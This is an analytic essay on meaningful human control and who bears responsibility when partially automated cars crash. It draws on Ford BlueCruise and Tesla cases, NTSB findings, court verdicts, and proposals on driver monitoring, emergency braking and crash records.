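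Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. The Mach-E's monitor similarly misclassified a look at a phone as a look at the windshield.

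The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to several people. If a driver, through no fault of their own, could not have prevented a crash, responsibility may trace back to the designers. Users have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. Ford made the check harder by leaving out of its manual the speed above which the cruise control ignores stationary cars.

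The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so no one satisfies the condition.

### Cars with two modes

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the theory to "dual-mode" cars, which either a person or the automation can drive. They find that understanding is split here too. A carmaker may know the limits of the car and of its drivers but pass all responsibility to the drivers through terms and conditions. The drivers know they are responsible but overestimate the car or their own ability to take over.

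Most of their paper is about tracking. An older model by the traffic psychologist John Michon divides driving into strategic planning, tactical maneuvers and the operational work of steering and braking. Under that model, a person who only chooses the destination might count as controlling the car, a standard Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider too weak. They instead place reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the car does. An intention to brake now is "proximal", a plan to get home safely is more "distal", and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still. Distal reasons can belong to people outside the car, such as legislators.

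Their test case is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S running Autopilot hit a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was responsive to his proximal intentions, because it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that intention in two ways. Its sensors missed the truck, and before that, it didn't detect that he was unable to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

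Driver monitoring affects whether a car satisfies the tracking condition. A car that detects an absent driver and stops safely serves that driver's plan to get home, even though the driver does nothing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

They illustrate this with two simple rules. The car should ignore any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and respond to the most proximal reason that remains. In one of their fictional cases, Lucy is driving by hand in fog toward a wreck she can't see. The car steers around it, because her intention to go straight ahead conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the wreck but doesn't want to stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls for help, because the legal duty to assist victims overrides his plan.

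Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend this ranking for real cars, and they note that other rules could give drivers more freedom. John's case shows how much their idea of control differs from the ordinary one, since he would hardly say he was in control of that car.

A practical objection is that no car understands people's reasons well enough to rank them. One reply is that the system includes roads, laws and people as well as the car. A separate lane for automated vehicles, for example, helps the system respond to the reason for protecting cyclists without any computer having to understand it.

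### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties designers can work on. The table applies these properties to the two BlueCruise crashes, which happened after the paper appeared.

| Property | In the BlueCruise crashes |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it can operate and where it morally ought to, and it keeps to them | Hands-free mode kept running at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
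| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | The manual didn't mention the 65 mph threshold, and the monitor classed both drivers as attentive |
| People have the ability and authority to control the system | Both drivers could override the car, but one was looking at a display and the other was drunk |
| The system's actions link to people who are aware of their responsibility | The San Antonio car's incomplete gaze record made it harder to reconstruct what had happened |

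The third property is the most useful for judging a Level 2 driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority to do. A Level 2 driver has full authority, because the brake and steering wheel override the automation, and usually has full legal responsibility too. But the driver's ability declines over a long, dull drive. A carmaker can correct this mismatch by helping drivers stay able to intervene or by taking on some of the responsibility itself.

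The fourth property requires that people who make decisions about the system know they are responsible for its effects, and that investigators can trace a failure back to the decisions that led to it. Tracing is difficult when many people contributed, which philosophers call the "problem of many hands". In San Antonio, the people involved included the driver, the designers of the cruise control and monitor, and whoever wrote the manual. Newsday also reports that a driver who avoided the stopped Honda said its tail lights and hazard lights weren't working.

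Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but don't claim that they are sufficient. Each is a matter of degree.

### A driver who passes the monitor

A driver in a Level 2 car at 70 mph might face the windshield with one hand on the wheel while thinking about work. The monitor would class this driver as attentive, even if the driver hadn't noticed a stopped car coming into view ahead.

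Checking the tracking condition takes four steps.

1. Identify the relevant reasons. The driver wants to arrive unharmed, and the people in the stopped car have a claim not to be hit. Both are reasons to brake or steer away.
2. Check whether the automation responds. Its sensors won't confirm the stationary car in time, so it doesn't.
3. Check whether the driver responds. A driver who hasn't noticed the car forms no intention to brake, so there is no command for the automation to obey.
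4. Check whether the monitor makes up for this. It would have to detect the lapse and then warn the driver or slow the car. It detects nothing wrong.

The car and driver carry on as they would on an empty road, so tracking fails. It would fail even if the stopped car pulled away in time, because avoiding the crash would be luck.

Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the car's limits and their own responsibility. The driver probably knows that they are legally responsible, but may not know that the car does not respond to stationary vehicles at this speed. The engineers know this, but it is less clear that they see themselves as answerable for a crash when the manual assigns the whole task to the driver. If nobody has both kinds of understanding, tracing fails as well. If a manager at the carmaker has both, the condition is met, but responsibility then falls on the manager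 as well as, or instead of, the driver.

The Volvo test-track experiments suggest that one sentence about the threshold in the manual is too low a standard for meeting the condition, since more than a quarter of the drivers trained on the car's limits still crashed. A carmaker could argue that the condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand", and that such a sentence puts every owner in that position.

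A hand on the wheel does not prove that either condition is met. The hand is there whether the road is clear or blocked, so its presence doesn't vary with the reasons for braking. It also doesn't show what the driver believes about the car or about their own responsibility. It does show that the driver can use their authority quickly, but the driver first has to recognize a reason to do so.

### How well the theory holds up

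Critics, including the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who wrote about meaningful human control in the context of weapons, have called it ill-defined or said that it ignores how people actually operate these systems. The four properties partly answer them, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the properties don't settle how much control is enough or supply ready-made measurements. A regulator couldn't write "sufficient tracking" into a test procedure. A vague standard can still be used to identify clear failures, such as the driver thinking about work. Cummings is much more concrete about the BlueCruise crashes. In a comment quoted by Newsday, she says that letting people take their hands off the wheel will probably lead them to take their minds off driving too.

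Another dispute is about whose reasons a system must track, and what kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human ones. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that the system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. In the Philadelphia crash, if the driver had set the car to travel at 72 mph, the car did what she intended. But it did not respond to her strong reasons to go slower in a work zone.

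Veluwenkamp also sees a drawback in the theory's conflict with many versions of consequentialism. If tracking helps determine who is responsible, the reasons tracked must be agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who the person is, as a driver's special duty to their own passengers does. Those versions of consequentialism treat reasons as the same for everyone, so people who accept them can't accept this account of control without changing something.

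Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a car should track. This disagreement is a serious problem in John's case, where freedom and the duty to help conflict. It matters much less when another car is stopped ahead on a highway, because every plausible list of reasons includes not hitting it.

Even if people agreed on the reasons, someone would have to measure control. George, Suryana and colleagues tried to do this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), using 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept to 50 km/h by itself and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, it silently steered toward a motorcyclist and the driver had to prevent a collision. In half of these trials, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time.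 In the others, the automation gave way completely when the driver applied force, and took over again afterward. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with several statements, including one that they had had sufficient control.

Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering. But the researchers had predicted 15 links between behavior and ratings, and the data confirmed only one: drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other more.

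Contrary to the prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency could explain this, but it doesn't fit with shared steering producing both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may feel more like control. Whatever the explanation, a driver's feeling of control looks like poor evidence of actual control. Drivers' feeling that the automation understood them is just as unreliable, since the automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to them.

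The researchers present their findings as preliminary evidence for the method. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. They had no pedals and knew that the automation might fail. Tracking may be easier to measure directly, as the Volvo researchers did, by staging hazards and counting how often the car and driver together avoid them.

Under the theory, a designer's control can also be enough, since the car may respond to the designer's reasons instead of the driver's. This is plausible for a driverless train on a fenced track, but it doesn't work for a Level 2 car that depends on the driver to notice what the sensors miss. If the design alone is enough to keep the car under control, the carmaker should answer for the hazards the design misses. Otherwise, the driver has to be able to provide the control that the design doesn't.

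### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator with little control over an automated system is blamed when it fails. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise warn against treating people as an "ethical or legal scapegoat". George and colleagues cite earlier findings that outside observers may wrongly blame the drivers of partially automated cars.

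Whether a person who takes the blame in this way is a scapegoat depends partly on how they came to have so little control. If a driver's attention fades after forty dull minutes and the monitor reports no problem, the driver has lost control in a way that the designers could have predicted. A driver who gets drunk before setting off has given up control. The design may be at fault in both cases, but even a serious fault by the carmaker can leave the driver just as responsible, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide.

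### What prosecutors and juries have done

The case closest to Elish's description occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The test driver, whose job was to supervise the car, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

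The NTSB had blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers and its lack of safeguards against complacency. Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before impact but had not correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the driver was a paid supervisor who chose to watch a show. But the only criminal conviction was the driver's, although Uber had made most of the decisions about how the car and its supervision worked.

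Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending in late March 2026, with no trial date, according to Newsday. The case almost exactly matches the philosophers' standard example of tracing. If the prosecution proves its case, her responsibility traces back to her decision to drive after drinking, even if she could have done little in the last five seconds. But a trial about her conduct won't establish whether Ford should have sold a monitor that couldn't detect a drunk driver.

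A civil jury in Florida divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

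In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reports that compensatory damages were $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

Part of Tesla's defense was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the car followed McGee's proximal intention, which conflicted with his plan to arrive safely. Under their example rules, it should have ignored the pedal, as Lucy's car ignored her steering. Few drivers would want a car that often overrode them, and a wrong decision could itself cause a crash. Tesla would find it harder to explain why the car let a driver who was looking for a phone keep using Autopilot.

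Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The two sides also dispute the amount. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would cap the punitive award at $129 million and its total bill at $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the cap at $387 million and leave the jury's $200 million punitive award unchanged.

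On July 9, 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages are for punishing wrongdoing, and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury did find that, but a party with a third of the responsibility may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation also denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible, which is a stronger argument if the court accepts it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

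The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" matters most for driver monitoring. If the court agrees, it could become harder to fault a carmaker for a weak monitor when its competitors' monitors were just as weak. A trade association for insurers supports the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, although insurers fund the IIHS ratings that press carmakers to improve their monitors.

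### What the name tells the driver

A car's name can affect tracing because it shapes what drivers think the car can do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the name "Autopilot" may have weakened the driver's sense of responsibility in the 2016 crash.

Osmonbekov reports that Tesla added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about its software. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also found that Tesla had violated state law, though the company avoided a halt to its California sales. The new name is an improvement because it makes clear that drivers must supervise the car. But it doesn't identify the hazards the car will miss, so it provides only part of the understanding that tracing requires.

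Some buyers are suing Tesla over its promises about self-driving. Tesla argues that they can't sue as a group because nothing proves that they all saw the statement in question on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Whatever the legal merits, this is a reason to pay particular attention to product names, because even an owner who never read a particular web page has almost certainly seen the name.

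### Responsibility under conditional automation

The case for holding the maker responsible is much stronger at Level 3, because tracking then depends on the maker's sensors and software. Mercedes-Benz has said it will accept responsibility if its Level 3 system causes a crash while driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once fully in force, will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself and make a company answerable instead.

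Responsibility is hardest to assign during the handover. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count time as part of a person's ability, so a car that alerts the driver only at the last second reduces the driver's control. In the earlier example of a blocked lane, the time budget is 5.5 seconds and a driver reading a magazine needs 6.1. If the law returned responsibility to the driver at the takeover request, that driver would be responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Responsibility should return only when the driver has had enough time to take over safely. A driver who ignores a timely request may still be responsible, as may one who has fallen asleep in a car that permits only reading.

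### Drivers who are unable to supervise

Tesla has promoted FSD to older people as a way to keep their independence. The company reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying FSD in a Cybertruck and wrote that it "can give you back your freedom". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had already listed independence for seniors, along with avoiding accidents, among the moral reasons an automated car might serve. These two goals can conflict when the car needs a capable supervisor.

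Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study which found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be responsible for crashes involving right turns. They were also more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of poorer vision or slower reactions. The study did not test how well people supervise automation. But NHTSA is investigating how FSD behaves at red lights, so some older drivers may have the most difficulty in the same situations where the car most needs their help.

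A driver with poor vision or slow reactions still controls the car in some ways. She decides whether and where to travel, and she can press the brake. But if she can't spot a car running a red light and stop it in time, she has authority without ability and doesn't control what happens at that intersection. Under the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, she can't be fully responsible for failing to stop it.

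She may still be responsible for having set off if she knew that her reactions were too slow to supervise the car, much as a drunk driver is responsible for deciding to drive. The comparison is imperfect, because people often don't notice a gradual decline, and Tesla's advertising told her that the car was for people like her. Tesla is then partly responsible. Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that a company shouldn't market technology that needs a capable supervisor to people who can't drive safely without it.

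Age alone doesn't determine whether someone can supervise a car. Many people in their eighties can, and many younger drivers can't because of illness, medication or exhaustion. FSD may also make some impaired drivers safer than they would be driving by hand, even if they supervise it badly. That would be a good reason to let them use it, but it wouldn't show that they control it. If the car is safe mainly because of its software, the company that makes it should bear more of the responsibility when the software fails.

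## What a well-designed arrangement would require

It isn't fair to hold drivers responsible for what they can't do, so a carmaker has to give them a job that people are able to perform, and the car has to handle the rest. Five requirements follow, and the evidence for them varies widely. In the table, "strong" means several kinds of study agree, including studies of real driving or real crashes. "Partial" means some experiments or crash investigations support the requirement. "Argued" means the requirement rests on untested reasoning.

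| Requirement | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A task people can perform | Strong on the problem, partial or argued on the remedies | Laboratory, test-track and road studies agree that people supervise badly for long spells, but few test alternatives |
| A measure matched to the task | Partial | Crashes and road tests show what poor monitors miss, but not that better ones prevent crashes |
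| A fallback that works without the driver | Strong for emergency braking in general, partial at highway speed | Current cars still struggle at high speed and in the dark |
| Limits on the automation where supervision cannot succeed | Partial | Braking distances are simple physics, but nobody has measured how many crashes the limits would prevent |
| Proof from real use | Argued | Current crash data can't show whether any system meets this standard |

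### Keeping the driver active

Warnings are meant to regain the attention of a driver who has already lost focus. The NTSB thinks it is better to design the automation so that the driver stays involved, for example by sharing the steering. The key setting is the override threshold, the force a driver must apply to the wheel before the automation yields. With a low threshold, the driver can easily adjust the car's position in its lane, but the car also holds the center of the lane less precisely. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which this kind of steering improved driver engagement. Drivers can feel the car wander slightly, which discourages them from leaving all the driving to the automation.

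The virtual-reality experiment by George and colleagues also supports shared steering, because drivers reacted faster when they and the automation steered together. But the automation's error in that experiment was to steer toward a motorcyclist, which drivers can feel through the wheel. They feel nothing when the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle. When Volvo's test track was used to study that kind of failure, 9 of the 30 trained drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel hit the object, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. The difference could easily be chance, and the drivers only had to hold the wheel, not steer with the automation, so the result isn't evidence against shared steering. But it suggests that shared steering can't replace watching the road.

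Letting drivers share the steering achieves little unless the car requires their input. BlueCruise accepts small steering corrections without switching off, yet the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. According to the NTSB, the benefit of shared steering exists only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so a carmaker has to choose between that benefit and hands-free driving.

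A structured task would occupy the driver's mind. In the simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues, drivers rated their workload lower with a memory task than when they only had to wait. But the 1993 flight-simulation study of complacency suggests that added tasks can make monitoring worse, since its participants missed many failures only when they also had to track a target and manage fuel.

The results may differ because a spoken memory task leaves the eyes free, while tracking and fuel management draw them away from monitoring. Neither kind of task requires people to look for hazards, but a task that is part of driving would, such as steering by hand for five minutes in every twenty. Twenty minutes is about when the flight-simulation participants began to miss more failures. It is not known whether such a schedule would keep drivers watching during the other fifteen minutes.

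### A measure that covers sobriety and the road

A supervising driver has to be watching the road, awake and sober, and a gaze monitor mainly checks whether the driver is watching. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver. A law of November 2021 gave the Department of Transportation three years to require impaired-driving technology in new passenger cars. The deadline passed without a rule, and under NHTSA's published schedule the agency would still be analyzing public comments until November 2026. NTSB has repeated its 2022 recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and then prevent or limit driving. A better gaze tracker might have detected the Philadelphia driver's phone use, but it would not have stopped her from setting off drunk.

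What a driver needs also depends on the hazard. In an experiment by Azimi and colleagues, the type of hazard affected takeovers more than the extra tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable maneuvers than crashed vehicles. This may only mean that a moving person takes longer to avoid, but it shows how much is missed by monitoring only the driver. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes NHTSA's plan to test a prototype that combines several data sources, including external ones. Such a monitor should use traffic data only to raise what it requires of the driver, never to lower it, because a car that misses a hazard will also misjudge how easy the road is.

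### Braking that stays on

The NTSB's advice to Ford covers driver monitoring and also the fallback, automatic emergency braking. It says drivers should not be able to switch off the braking while BlueCruise is running. This barely inconveniences drivers, but it helps only if the braking works at highway speed.

A federal standard from 2024 would require cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, day or night, and to at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph must begin braking hard at least 146 feet away to avoid a collision. A car at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance would still hit the obstacle, but at about 39 mph. In crash data that NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Even braking too late to prevent the San Antonio crash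 might therefore have saved the Honda driver's life. Above 62 mph, however, the standard doesn't specify how much the car must slow down.

The automatic emergency braking mandate originally gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposes moving the deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the change isn't final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and preliminary tests found that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

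If NHTSA is right that braking technology can't reliably stop a car from highway speed in the dark, that is a reason not to let drivers take their hands off the wheel in those conditions, as well as a reason to give carmakers more time.

### Limits on speed and place

Supervision can't succeed unless the driver has enough time to notice a hazard and respond. Lower speed gives the driver more time and shortens the braking distance. Under NTSB's assumptions of a dry road and very hard braking, a car needs about 146 feet to stop from 62 mph, 237 feet from 80 mph and 460 feet from 113 mph. BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph in its hands-free mode and up to 113 mph in its hands-required mode, a speed NTSB calls "clearly excessive".

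Ford already has the means to set a lower limit. Its Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits from road signs and maps and adjusts the car's speed to match. But drivers can use BlueCruise without this feature, or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was going about 27 mph over, so NTSB inferred that the feature was off. Even if it had been on, its highest setting would have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

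The NTSB recommended that Ford base BlueCruise's speed tolerances on the road, the traffic and what the system can do. It also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for all carmakers, including maximum speeds based on each system's abilities.

Limits on where a system can operate already work this way in part. BlueCruise's hands-free mode runs only on certain mapped highways, a restriction the NTSB praised because it doesn't depend on the driver's judgment. But the hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, and neither mode adapts to work zones unless lanes close or become too narrow.

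Some drivers will object to a car that keeps to the speed limit while others pass it, and they may turn the automation off. That is acceptable if they then steer by hand and the emergency braking stays on.

### Crashes that nobody records or reports

Proof from real use depends on records, and the records from the two BlueCruise crashes were poor. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module stored nothing about the crash. The continuous stream of BlueCruise data to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact, although other transmitted data included the last two alerts to the driver. In Philadelphia, the module kept only 2 seconds of data from before the crash. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

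Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores basic facts such as speed before a crash. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 to 20 seconds, but the rule doesn't cover automation. NHTSA had planned to add it but dropped the plan in 2025. NTSB wants recorders in all new Level 2 cars to store whether the system was available, whether it was on or wouldn't start, and any alerts and faults. European rules already require recorders to store the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

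The national crash reports have a different gap, because they depend on carmakers learning about crashes. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each, eight had filed between 10 and 31, and two others had filed 60 and 99. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. Ford's cars don't transmit whether an airbag has deployed, and at most two of Ford's 35 reports began with transmitted data. A carmaker that rarely hears about crashes will look safe in these figures. The NTSB wants every new Level 2 car to notify its maker of a reportable crash.

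Complete crash counts still wouldn't give crash rates, because carmakers don't have to report how far people drive with the automation on. In 2017 NTSB asked NHTSA to require those mileage figures. NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as not acceptably handled, and its new recommendations to NHTSA, though otherwise sensible, are weaker because they don't mention mileage.

### How Ford and NHTSA have responded

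NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford on April 14 and asked for replies within 90 days. No formal reply from NHTSA or Ford appears to be public. In late June, NHTSA's list of open NTSB recommendations didn't include the new ones and still showed two older ones on driver monitoring that NTSB had closed in March.

Ford initially promised to take the advice "under serious consideration" and pointed to alcohol as a key factor. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that drivers must have emergency braking on to use BlueCruise version 1.4 or later, so newer cars already meet that recommendation. Ford also said that BlueCruise doesn't work above 80 mph, but in NTSB's account that limit applies only to the hands-free mode. Ford said the investigation did not find that the operation of its speed-control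 feature contributed to either crash, but NTSB listed the feature's poor integration with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash.

Shepardson reported on the day of the hearing that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise. Ford is also expanding what the driver has to supervise. Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next generation will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges and interchanges, and that Ford sees it as a step toward point-to-point driving.

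NHTSA told Reuters in March that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending. One, an engineering analysis of collisions with stationary vehicles, covers 129,222 vehicles by NHTSA's estimate and has been open since January 2025 with no published outcome. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Feedback on Driver Monitoring System Study Forms* (2026) also describes an experiment the agency is planning, partly on roads around Phoenix, on how people use monitored Level 2 systems. This work could support a performance standard later, but NHTSA has not proposed one.

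### Cabin data and drivers the camera misreads

Better records require storing data from a camera pointed at the driver's face. Monitoring alone doesn't, because the car can analyze each image and discard it at once. The EU regulation that mandates distraction-warning systems bars them from recording continuously or sharing their data with third parties, and requires them to delete the data immediately after processing.

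A crash record can also be small. Thirty seconds of gaze zones, stored ten times a second, takes 300 short entries and no images. But images sometimes show what gaze data misses. The one image from the Philadelphia car showed the object in the driver's hand, while the gaze data classed her as attentive. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite everything continuously and save a few images only after a crash or an automatic stop.

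Drivers also need to know who will see the data. Tesla employs people to label video from customers' cars, and several former labelers described to Reuters what they had watched. Their accounts concern the road outside, but a carmaker that uploaded cabin video to improve its monitor would let its staff watch drivers and passengers too. Ford transmits data only with the owner's consent, but the owner may not be the person driving. Insurers could also use attention scores, and if a poor score raised premiums, drivers would have another reason to defeat the camera. Restricting the data to safety purposes is debated, but it would protect drivers and give them less reason to defeat the camera.

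A monitor can also be accurate on average but fail badly for a minority of drivers. Suppose it checks attentive drivers every ten seconds and wrongly flags 1% of checks overall. The rate could be 0.5% for 95% of drivers and 10.5% for the other 5%. The majority would get about two false warnings an hour, and the minority about 38. Drivers in the minority might have a drooping eyelid, a squint, an artificial eye or glasses that reflect the camera's light. A driver with a stiff neck may check the side of the car using only the mirrors, and one who steers with one hand may not register on a sensor designed for two.

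Euro NCAP requires monitors to work across ages, skin tones and a range of eyelid openings, but a monitor can pass a spot check without anyone knowing its error rate for each group. Carmakers should publish those rates, including the worst. They should also offer another, equally demanding way to show attention, since a simple exemption would attract people who want to evade the monitor. For some drivers, no reliable alternative may exist yet. They would lose automated steering, which is a hardship if driving tires or hurts them, but they should keep emergency braking.

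### The case for abandoning supervised automation

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, decided early on to build only cars that need no supervisor, after employees who tried a car that needed supervision on the highway stopped paying attention.

There is a good case for following its example. People are bad at supervising automation, and more reliable automation can make them worse at it. Monitoring systems help, but drivers learn to satisfy them without paying attention. The people in the stopped cars never agreed to take this risk. If the main benefit is comfort for the driver, the carmaker should have to show that the system doesn't make other people less safe.

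But waiting has drawbacks too. Cars that need no supervisor may remain limited to certain places for years, and drivers without partial automation also get tired and use their phones. Employees stopped watching an experimental car, but some drivers might still watch a well-designed one. "Supervised automation" also covers very different tasks, from helping the car steer at 50 mph to sitting with hands off the wheel at 80. The evidence best supports giving up hands-free supervision, at least at speeds where automatic braking can't be relied on to stop the car for an obstacle.

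### Does imperfect supervision still beat unaided driving?

The opposite position is that a half-attentive person and a machine together may crash less than a person alone. This is plausible because the two can fail at different moments. If the driver misses 5% of hazards and the car misses 5% of those, together they miss very few, as long as the car's help doesn't make the driver much less attentive.

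Partial automation has to do better than a car with emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, not just better than unaided driving, because a buyer can have those features without automated steering. IIHS made this comparison in its study of Nissans and BMWs and, after controlling for other factors such as headlight quality, found no lower crash rate with Level 2.

IIHS's finding is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If people used the automation for a tenth of their miles and it cut crashes by 20% on those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 2%, which a study could easily miss. The cars in the study are also old. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether a recent system is safer, but carmakers can't cite it as evidence that one is.

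Tesla makes much larger claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD). In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say that executives have called it ten times safer than a human driver and that Elon Musk presented a chart showing 85% fewer crashes. The senators draw largely on a Reuters investigation to identify four problems with the company's method.

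| Tesla's choice | Why it favors FSD | A fairer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Compares its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed | The national figure includes many milder crashes | Airbag crashes on both sides |
| Compares its cars with all cars on US roads | The average car is older and has fewer safety features | Other new cars with similar features |
| Counts a crash only if FSD was on within the last 5 seconds | A driver who takes over from a dangerous situation 10 seconds earlier drops out | NHTSA's 30 seconds |
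| Relies on data the cars transmit | A severe crash can destroy the transmitter | Police and insurance records as well |

An example with invented numbers illustrates the combined effect of these choices. Suppose towed crashes are twice as common as airbag crashes, the average car crashes 1.5 times as often as a new one, and Tesla's count misses 15% of its own crashes. A system with no effect on safety would then look 2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.85 = 3.5 times safer. A system with an apparent 85% reduction in crashes would look 6.7 times safer, but would really be 6.7 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.9, times safer. The real distortions could be smaller, or large enough to eliminate the advantage. The calculation also ignores that drivers choose where to use FSD.

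The senators' letter also has weak points. The former Tesla employees it quotes saw serious failures, but their accounts can't show how often such failures happen. The senators also accuse Tesla of redacting "all details" of its reported crashes, but Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that carmakers may withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Those fields are still among the most useful for understanding why a crash happened.

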